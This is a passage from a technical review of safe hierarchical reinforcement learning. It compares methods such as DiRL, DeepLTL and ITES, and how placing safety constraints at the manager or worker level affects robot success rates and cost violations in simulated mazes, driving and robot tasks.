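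A rule that the robot must never enter both the workshop and the kitchen can also be handled by splitting the task into two versions, one done entirely outside the workshop and the other entirely outside the kitchen. The robot commits to one version at the start, so it doesn't need to remember which of the two rooms it has entered. But three independent rules of this kind would give eight versions of the task.

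*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) turns a SPECTRL task into a graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks. Each edge has a set of safe trajectories. An "ensuring" clause applies to every edge in its scope and removes any trajectory that breaks the clause at any step. The paper proves that a trajectory satisfies the original task exactly when it satisfies the graph. Dividing the task therefore loses none of its requirements, and any violation must come from a worker that fails its own subtask.

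The method, DiRL, trains a separate worker for each edge. Its manager is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path in a graph. DiRL repeats the following steps.

1. It picks the unprocessed region that the robot can reach with the highest estimated probability of success.
2. It runs the workers trained so far and saves the states in which they arrive there.
3. It trains a worker for each edge leading out of the region, starting from those saved states.
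4. It estimates how often each new worker reaches the next region safely.

The process ends when the region it picks completes the task. DiRL trains workers only when the search needs them, so it can skip many edges.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a simulated building with 16 rooms, on five tasks of increasing length. In each part of a task, the agent could go through either of two rooms to reach the next room, and had to avoid an obstacle. DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, while none of the baselines got past the second. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. DiRL also did better than the baselines at using a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and move it to a goal.

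In these results, a delivery counts as a success only if the robot obeys the avoidance clause. But hitting the obstacle and never arriving both count as failures, so the success rate alone doesn't show how often the robot broke the clause.

### Multiplying success rates

If the worker for the first leg succeeds with probability 0.95 and the worker for the second with probability 0.90, the whole task should succeed with probability

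$$0.95\times0.90=0.855.$$

DiRL gives each edge a weight of $-\log P(e)$, where $P(e)$ is its success probability, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the whole task succeeds with at least this probability. The actual probability can be higher, because the robot may fail on the planned path and still complete the task by another.

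The product doesn't require the two legs to be independent, but 0.90 has to be the success rate from the states in which successful first legs end. Suppose a designer instead tests the second worker from random positions around the badge printer. From the near side it always succeeds, and from the far side it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average of 0.90. If the first worker always stops on the far side, the real probability for the task is

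$$0.95\times0.80=0.76.$$

DiRL avoids this error by starting each worker from the saved arrival states, which requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has already reached. As with learned costs, retraining an earlier worker can make the figures out of date.

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, require more of each worker so that they can reuse it. Worker $c$ has a set of entry states $\mathcal I_c$, a set of exit states and a time limit. From every entry state it has to reach an exit in time with probability at least $p_c$:

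$$P(\text{reach an exit in time}\mid s)\ge p_c\quad\text{for all } s\in\mathcal I_c.$$

Every exit state of one worker must also be in the next worker's entry set. In the badge example, $p_c$ for the second worker could be at most 0.80, so the product would be 0.76. That figure is pessimistic if most first legs end on the near side, but it is valid however the first worker meets its requirement.

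The main example is a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava. Touching the lava fails the whole task, and the robot has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. The manager's model of the labyrinth has one success probability for each worker, and an optimiser calculates how high each has to be. If the route has five rooms with equal requirements, each worker has to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. If one worker can't get above 97 per cent, the other four have to reach 99.5 per cent, or the manager has to choose another route.

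This method divides a limit among workers, which Pankayaraj and Varakantham considered too hard to do with cost budgets. It is easier here because the manager changes the division after each round of training, once it has estimates of what the workers can do. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), the original version of the work, found that the system avoided hard parts of the labyrinth if the workers there didn't learn well enough within their training budget. The system never trained workers it didn't need. In one later test, it correctly predicted, without taking a step in a new environment, that a new combination of existing workers would meet its requirement there.

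Neary and colleagues prove that if every worker meets its requirement, some combination of the workers meets the requirement for the whole task. In practice, the researchers estimate the workers' success from sampled runs. When the entry set is continuous, these runs cannot test every state in it, so the estimates used in the proof are less certain than the proof itself.

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) assigns the avoidance clause to the workers. The environment is a map of rooms with moving obstacles. For each room and each exit, a worker learns to leave by that exit without entering a bad state. The manager's formula contains only "eventually reach the target room", but the manager still takes safety into account because it chooses exits by the workers' probabilities of getting through safely.

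The manager can't do calculations with a large neural network, so Delgrange and colleagues train each worker together with a small model of its room. They prove high-probability bounds on the gap between the model's predictions and the worker's real performance. A worker's success also depends on which door the robot enters through. To reuse workers on different maps, they estimate how often the robot uses each entrance under a manager that chooses at random. The final manager may use the entrances in different proportions, but in their tests the success rates were close to the predictions. A standard method without a hierarchy never learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards to guide it.

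Each room has a fixed set of bad states, which suits "always avoid". For the badge rule, a worker in a corridor beside the lab would need two versions, one for before the agent has the badge and one for after. The manager could enforce "never both" by itself if the workshop and kitchen were each a whole room on the map and the workers always left by the exits the manager chose.

### Turning the clause into a cost

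The Logical Options Framework trains one option for each subgoal and plans over them with an automaton. It turns "never touch water" into a fixed penalty for each step in water, which it adds to the ordinary cost of moving. The clause therefore has the weaknesses of fixed penalties described earlier, and the robot drives through the water if the detour around it is long enough.

Araki and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may break a rule when no safe route exists. Their formulation gives an infinite penalty for not finishing and a finite one for a violation, so the best policy in that case is to break the rule and finish. Their guarantee covers the events the task requires but does not rule out the ones it forbids. They suggest ending the episode at a violation if safety matters more. But every step has a negative reward in their scheme, so the robot would avoid further negative rewards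 by ending early. Unless the violation also had a large penalty, driving into the water could become the best way to end the episode.

"Until" clauses cause a further difficulty because each option trains separately, with no record of which subgoals the robot has already reached. A basic option therefore can't drop the ban on the lab once the robot has the badge. To fix this, Araki and colleagues add a "safety twin" of the badge, a second statement that is true in the same place but belongs to the safety rules. Each option then learns a policy for every state of those rules, and the manager gives the option the current state when it starts. Two subgoals and two states require four policies, although the badge task uses only two of them.

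The experiments provide little evidence about avoidance. Only one of the three test environments, a grid with delivery points, had obstacles, and Araki and colleagues measured total reward rather than violations. They did show that options are easy to reuse, since the manager needed only 10 to 50 retraining steps after a change of task.

Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, make the opposite trade-off. A reward machine is an automaton that also determines the reward, and the agent learns a separate policy for each of the automaton's states. The "no badge yet" policy can therefore learn to avoid the lab, while the "has the badge" policy learns to enter it. But the policies are specific to one automaton, so they may need retraining if the owner changes the order of the task. In Araki and colleagues' tests, reward machines learned much more slowly than options.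 In the two continuous environments, they eventually earned more reward than options because they could pass through one subgoal in a way that suited the next.

### A badge with no dry way out

Passing every clause down correctly can still leave the robot stuck. Suppose one badge printer is at reception, 20 metres away, and another is at the security office, 50 metres away. The security office has a dry route to the lab, but the door at reception locks behind the robot and the only other way out is across a wet floor. A worker told to reach a badge quickly while avoiding water and the lab goes to reception. It completes its task, but the next worker has no dry route to the lab.

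When water blocks its route, a worker strictly banned from entering water stops, while one that is only penalized for wet steps drives through. Araki and colleagues tested a greedy manager that always picks the nearest subgoal, and it received less reward than one that planned the whole task. In their illustration, the greedy choice only made the route longer, but with an avoidance clause it can make the task impossible.

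DiRL's search can also make this mistake. If both printers belong to one region called "badge", the first worker learns to reach whichever is easier, and the search doesn't account for what happens next. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that the best plan may differ between states in the same region. A designer can fix this example by making each printer a separate region. The path through reception then has a success probability of zero on its second edge, so DiRL chooses the security office. But this requires the designer to know in advance which differences within a region will matter.

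*DeepLTL* deals with the problem by giving the worker the whole sequence of remaining tasks, each with its own forbidden set. One network learns to follow random sequences of this kind, with a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a forbidden set, which also ends the episode. For a new formula, the system lists the possible sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted value. It can therefore choose the security office even though reception is closer.

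The comparison covered 16 tasks in three simulated environments. The table gives the range of success rates across the tasks in each environment. LTL2Action feeds the formula itself into the network. GCRL-LTL plans a route through the automaton but accounts for avoidance only while executing that route.

| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of letters, 5 tasks | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
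| Robot among coloured zones, 6 tasks | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| Overlapping regions, 5 tasks | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

*DeepLTL* matched or beat both on every task. Jackermeier and Abate take its higher success rates as a sign that it handles safety better. That is plausible, but the rates also count robots that ran out of time as failures.

The forbidden sets are only soft constraints, however. If the only route to the goal has a 40 per cent chance of a violation, trying it has an undiscounted expected return of about $0.6-0.4=0.2$, while standing still returns 0, so the worker tries. Discounting also favours speed over safety. Jackermeier and Abate give an example in which one action always satisfies the formula, while another makes progress twice as fast but fails forever with probability 0.01. With almost any discount factor, the agent prefers the faster action. They describe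 a different discount that removes this preference but did not test it.

Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, change the definition of the subgoal itself. The first worker no longer has to reach a badge. It has to reach a badge in a state from which the robot can still do the rest of the task. They build this on the worst-margin values of reachability analysis. If $r_{\text{badge}}(s)$ is positive at a printer and $V_{\text{rest}}(s)$ is the best achievable score for the remaining task, the new target is

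$$r_{\text{new}}(s)=\min\{r_{\text{badge}}(s),\,V_{\text{rest}}(s)\}.$$

Suppose $r_{\text{badge}}$ is 1 at both printers, while $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −1.5 at reception and 0.4 at the security office. The new target is −1.5 at reception, which no longer counts as a place to collect a badge, and 0.4 at the security office, which still does.

$V_{\text{rest}}$ has to cover the whole remaining task at once. From reception the robot can reach the desk, by driving through the water, and it can stay dry, by parking. It can't do both. In general,

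$$V[\mathsf F\,\text{desk}\wedge\mathsf G\,\text{dry}](s)\;\le\;\min\big\{V[\mathsf F\,\text{desk}](s),\;V[\mathsf G\,\text{dry}](s)\big\},$$

so a manager that checks the two separately can approve a subgoal that leaves the robot trapped.

Sharpless and colleagues train all these values together in one network, updating each subtask's value from the current estimates for the subtasks that follow. In a simple simulated task with targets in a fixed order, the agent reliably reached up to 128 of them while avoiding buildings. The method also had the highest success rate in three harder simulations, including one in which a team herds other robots through a gap, and it worked on real drones and a four-legged robot. But when the agent may visit the targets in any order, $N$ targets require $2^N-1$ values, so ten targets require 1,023.

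A deadline can be passed back in a similar way. Suppose the wet-floor rule ends at noon, when the cleaner finishes. The robot doesn't need to reach any particular place before then, but at noon it has to be somewhere from which it can finish the delivery. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines a task that ends either when the robot reaches a target or when it is in a suitable state at a set time. The value of the later task determines which states are suitable.

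These methods are exact only when outcomes are deterministic. Sharpless and colleagues note that their equations become inequalities when the values are averages over random outcomes, as they would be for a robot that sometimes skids. Learned values also contain errors, and *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) warns that the rules for switching between controllers may give bad results if the values are inaccurate.

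Even a perfect value function can lead to endless delay. In an example from So and colleagues, the agent only has to reach the second of two positions eventually. It can do so in one step at any time, so waiting has the same value as going, and an agent that always picks an action with the highest value may wait forever. To force the agent to start, they set a timer to the shortest time in which the best score is still possible.

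They also use the values to filter another policy's actions. In a test with a small drone, a filter that enforced only the avoidance clause kept the drone safe but let it violate the overall specification. A filter built from the whole formula's value satisfied both parts, because it also blocked safe actions that would have made the rest of the task impossible.

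## Experiments that remove the constraint from one level or the other

The most direct way to compare placements is to train the same system several times, with the safety constraint on the manager, the worker, both or neither. Gorbov and colleagues did this with their ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety) method. Most other studies tested only some of these combinations, or changed something else along with the constraint.

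### What ITES constrains at each level

In the maze and robot-arm tasks, the ITES manager learns to choose the subgoal $g$ that maximises

$$Q(s,g) - 20\,D(s,g) + 800\,p(g) - \lambda\,Q_c(s,g).$$

$Q$ is the expected reward, and $D$ is a penalty for subgoals too far away to reach within one interval. A classifier supplies $p(g)$, the probability that the subgoal itself is safe. $Q_c$ is the expected cost from the current decision to the end of the episode, including the journey to the subgoal. Training adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and leaves the other weights fixed.

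The worker learns to maximise

$$Q_{\text{worker}}(s,a) + 6\,p(s_n),$$

where $Q_{\text{worker}}$ is its expected reward for closeness to the subgoal, and $s_n$ is the state that a learned world model predicts $n$ steps ahead. The manager acts every 20 steps in these tasks, and $n$ is a random number from 1 to 19. Over many updates, the worker therefore maximises the average safety of its predicted route,

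$$\frac{1}{19}\sum_{n=1}^{19} p(s_n).$$

Averaging safety over a route dilutes the effect of a single unsafe step. Suppose one route has nine safe steps and one unsafe step, while each of the ten steps on another route has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Both routes have an average safety of 0.9 and one expected unsafe step, so a budget would allow both or neither. But the first route always breaks a ban on unsafe steps, while the second, if the chances are independent, breaks it about 65 per cent of the time.

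In the maze, one certain violation among the 19 predicted steps lowers the worker's objective by $6/19 \approx 0.32$. The worker will accept the violation whenever the unsafe route earns more than 0.32 extra reward for closeness. Summing the predictions instead of averaging them would rank the routes in the same order, since the sum is 19 times the average. To enforce a ban, the worker would have to score each route by its least safe step.

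### Results against the cost limit

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on three long tasks. Two use the four-legged maze robot, one in a C-shaped maze and the other in a W-shaped maze. In the third, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target, and each step with the object in a forbidden area adds 1 to the cost. The table compares ITES with whichever flat method reached the goal most often. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

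| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Best flat success | Cost of that flat method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 ± 17.3 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W maze | 200 | 35% | 183 ± 16.5 | 5% | 154 |
| Pusher | 25 | 42% | 12.8 ± 0.87 | 5% | 54.7 |

The hierarchy has a clear advantage in the C maze, where the flat methods that met the limit mostly stood still and those that ever reached the goal all exceeded the limit. In the W maze, five of the six flat methods met the limit and had lower costs than ITES, although they almost never reached the goal. The limit is also loose, since it lets the robot spend 200 of its 500 steps close to a wall.

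Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES consistently met the limit across training runs. The spread of costs in the C maze doesn't fit that claim. Costs can't be negative, so if five runs all stayed within the limit of 25 and averaged 15.2, their standard deviation could be at most about 13.6. The reported standard deviation is 17.3, so at least one run must have exceeded 25. If that figure describes single episodes instead of training runs, at least one episode exceeded 25, which a limit on average cost permits.

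Standing still does not explain the results in simpler tasks. In one of these, a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 40. ITES and PPO-Lagrangian, a flat method with a Lagrange multiplier, both had an average cost of 21.72. ITES earned a reward of 18.3 and PPO-Lagrangian 13.3, though PPO-Lagrangian's results varied widely between runs.

### Switching off one level of ITES

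Gorbov and colleagues built ITES on HRAC, a hierarchy with no safety terms. They also added a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's manager and called the result HRAC-LAG. With two reduced versions of ITES, this makes five systems that differ in their safety terms.

| Version | Manager: safe subgoal | Manager: future cost | Worker: predicted safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRAC | No | No | No |
| HRAC-LAG | No | Yes | No |
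| ITES without worker safety | Yes | Yes | No |
| ITES without manager safety | No | No | Yes |
| ITES | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the C maze, HRAC, HRAC-LAG and ITES reached the goal about equally often, and ITES reduced cost violations by 42 per cent. If that reduction is relative to HRAC-LAG's final cost, HRAC-LAG ended at about 26, just over the limit of 25. Gorbov and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy cost estimates in HRAC-LAG. But ITES adds both a subgoal classifier and a safety term for the worker, so this result doesn't show which of the two reduced the violations.

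Reduced versions of ITES help separate the effects of the two levels. Gorbov and colleagues trained each version five times in the C maze and plotted the cost of a test episode and the average cost per step over all of training. They report that the manager's safety terms lowered both substantially. Adding the worker's term lowered the cost further and made it vary less. The results were published as curves without a table of final values, so the order of the versions is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

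They attribute the extra variation without worker safety to violations on the way to safe subgoals. The variation appeared even though the manager's estimate $Q_c$ includes the cost of the journey. If the same subgoal sometimes leads to a journey without violations and sometimes to ten steps along the wall, the manager has to accept both or give up the subgoal.

In the version with safety only at the worker, the manager optimized only reward, and the worker looked at most 19 steps ahead and had no information about the budget. This version's higher cost fits the earlier argument about fixed penalties but doesn't prove it, because the worker was still learning.

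The relative importance of the two levels also depends on the weights. Gorbov and colleagues chose 800 for the manager's subgoal term and 6 for the worker's term by trial, and they mention no retuning for the versions that constrain only one level. A worker constrained alone might have done much better with a weight of 20. The maze also favors constraining the manager, because its walls never move and the manager can avoid most of the cost by keeping its subgoals away from them.

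Another test removed the manager. The flat policy kept the imagined safety check but could look only ten steps ahead, because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer periods. On a simple navigation task, its safety cost was much higher than ITES's. The hierarchy therefore also helps the worker's safety check, by giving the worker subgoals close enough for the world model to predict the whole path.

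In the driving comparison, ITES had a worse safety score than Safe HIRO, which uses a safety layer, but ITES never entered the dangerous zone. This does not cleanly compare a worker constraint with constraints at both levels, because Safe HIRO's manager may also account for safety. Gorbov and colleagues list Safe HIRO as having no mechanism for safe subgoals, but Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe what appears to be the same design with a manager that learns to keep the safety layer's corrections rare.

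### Other systems

Sahoo, Kumar and colleagues (2026) placed the constraint almost entirely at the manager in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped*. Every ten steps, the manager of their simulated two-legged robot sets a walking speed and a turning rate. The worker moves the joints and has no information about obstacles. The manager loses reward when the robot comes close to an obstacle and when a collision is predicted within 1.5 seconds.

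*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) includes the opposite arrangement as a baseline. A manager without a constraint chooses subgoals for a worker, which learns to reach them safely using a Lagrange multiplier.

*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) corrects both levels of a highway driving policy. If the manager's planned path is too risky, the system replaces it with the most valuable path below a risk threshold, or with the least risky path if none is below the threshold. The system can also shift the worker's steering and acceleration towards the commands of a conservative rule-based driver. If risk rises while the worker is following a path that needed no correction, the path ends early and the manager chooses again.

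The table sets these experiments beside others that added or removed a constraint at a known level.

| Study | Constraint added or removed | Level | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbov and colleagues, maze | Safe subgoals and future cost | Manager | Cost per episode | Substantially lower with it |
| Gorbov and colleagues, maze | Predicted safety | Worker | Cost per episode | Lower and less variable with it |
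| Sahoo and colleagues, two-legged robot | Closeness or collision penalty | Manager | Success | Much lower without either |
| Guo and colleagues, robot teams | Hard filter | Worker | Robots that stay safe | 32–74% without, 97–99.6% with |
| Ahmad and colleagues, road traffic | Barrier constraints | Worker | Vehicles that arrive | 0–14% without, 97–99% with |
| *Safety-Embedded MDP*, navigation | Lagrange multiplier | Worker | Cost in training | Always above zero |
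| Malik, power grid without outages | Shield on a flat policy | Actions | Steps survived out of 200 | 164 without, 188 with |
| Huang, intersections | Collision check on subgoals | Between manager and worker | Drives with a collision | 11.3% without, 3.3% with |
| Jin and colleagues, simulated highway | Risk correction | Both | Collision rate | 0.07% without, 0.03% with |

Hard constraints on the worker had the largest effects. The experiment by Guo and colleagues also provides evidence on whether a manager can defeat such a constraint, because their managers learned without any safety constraint while directing a fixed controller with a safety filter. With the filter alone, between 0.4 and 3.1 per cent of robots became unsafe, depending on the task. Adding the learned managers reduced this in all six tasks, to between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent. The managers had learned to coordinate the robots,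 so the filters probably had fewer difficult situations to resolve.

The managers mainly helped the robots reach their goals. In one drone task, the success rate was 43 per cent with the filter alone and 94 per cent with both the filter and the managers. In a task with bicycle-like robots, the filter alone raised the share that stayed safe from 61 to 97 per cent but lowered the success rate from 59 to 55 per cent. Guo and colleagues didn't test learned managers without the filter, so their results don't show how safe the robots would have been with managers alone.

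The road-traffic experiment by Ahmad and colleagues comes closer to testing that. When they replaced the skills with ones that had no barriers, almost no vehicles arrived, even though the managers' reward still included a penalty for collisions. This seems to conflict with the maze result, where most of the effect came from the manager's terms. The difference may be that a manager can learn where the walls are and plan around them, but another vehicle can move into the way after the manager has chosen a skill.

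A test by Ahmad and colleagues with random managers provides some evidence that barriers still prevent crashes when managers make poor requests. They report average times divided by the success rate. Multiplying by the success rate shows that the average time on the bottleneck layout rose from about 239 steps with trained managers to 600 with random ones. Crashes would tend to shorten the average, so many of the failures were probably vehicles that got stuck.

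The two-legged robot shows that a manager can handle moving hazards alone if it decides often enough. The robot collided in 2 per cent of trials with fixed obstacles and 12 per cent with moving ones. Its manager decides every 0.2 seconds. In that time, the robot and an obstacle moving towards it at full speed come about 18 centimetres closer, a third of the distance at which the penalty for closeness begins. A manager that decided every two seconds could not react before such an obstacle had covered the whole distance.

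Sahoo and colleagues also froze the worker and replaced the learned manager with standard path planners. Collisions then rose to between 20 and 45 per cent of trials with moving obstacles. A worker that has no information about obstacles is only as safe as its manager's commands. The comparison somewhat favours the learned manager, however, because the worker had trained with it.

A soft constraint on the worker gave much weaker results than a hard one. In *Safety-Embedded MDP*, the worker trained with a soft constraint never learned to be safe, even over short distances, and the combined system performed poorly. The full method, which uses trajectory optimisation, reached a cost of zero after training. This is evidence against training the worker with a soft constraint, but it reveals little about which level should hold the constraint. The worker was already unsafe with ordinary subgoals,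 so the experiment couldn't test whether a manager's subgoals would make an otherwise safe worker unsafe.

In Malik's experiments, the shielded controller with random proposals survived an average of 102 steps on the small grid under normal conditions, fewer than the 164 steps of a trained policy with no shield. The shield's one-step horizon may partly explain the difference.

### Comparisons that do not separate the levels

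The highway experiment switched both corrections on or off together, so it can't show which level prevented the collisions. The collision rates are also hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues don't define their unit. They ran 100 test episodes, so a single collision would already be 1 per cent of episodes, and the reported 0.03 per cent must refer to something smaller, such as a time step. A flat policy had a still lower rate of 0.01 per cent, at an average speed of 8.9 metres per second instead of 12.6.

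*Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) removed the hierarchy and a shield on sideways movement at the same time, because the shield could not work without the hierarchy. The flat policy learned to collide less often, but by the end of training it left the road in nearly every episode. Removing either the hierarchy or the shield could have caused it to leave the road. A car that leaves the road early also has less time to hit anything.

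*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) divided safety constraints by phase of movement instead of by level of hierarchy. An AI coding agent controls a robot arm, with one safety component for carrying objects and another for grasping and releasing them. Removing either one lowered the rate of safe success with every underlying model, and the carrying component mattered more. The agent's usual way of grasping tended to keep the gripper clear of nearby obstacles, but nothing in its own motion kept a carried object, such as a tall wine bottle, from hitting something. Similarly, in a hierarchy, the route to a safe waypoint can be unsafe.

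### Limits of the evidence

Five training runs per version is a small sample when the spread in cost is larger than the average cost, as it was in the C maze. Sahoo and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so their 100 trials measure how often one trained robot collides. Another training run might have produced a safer or less safe robot.

All the experiments in the table took place in simulation, where the designer decides what counts as harm. The maze's cost function assigns a value of 1 to any step close to the wall, whether the robot is passing slowly or about to hit the wall at full speed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, states more generally that a claim of safety is limited by the cost function or description of obstacles it relies on.

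The maze robot also has no sensor for obstacles. It observes its coordinates, joint angles and velocities, so its classifier can identify dangerous states only by learning which coordinates are near a wall, and it would be wrong in a maze with different walls. The experiment shows that the two levels can share what they have learned about one fixed map, which is easier than avoiding wet patches that appear in a different corridor each day.

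Gorbov and colleagues measured average cost over 40 test episodes, but did not report how often an episode exceeded the limit or the average cost of the worst episodes. Lu and colleagues reported both for their waypoint search. Gorbov and colleagues found lower variation with worker safety, which suggests fewer bad episodes, but we can't tell how many fewer from the measures they reported.

The designer also chooses what a subgoal can specify, and Gorbov and colleagues acknowledge that this has to be done by hand for each task. If a subgoal contains only a position, the manager can send the robot to a doorway but can't tell it to arrive at less than 2 metres per second. Researchers who use such subgoals may then credit the worker with preventing harm that the manager could have prevented if its subgoals could specify more.
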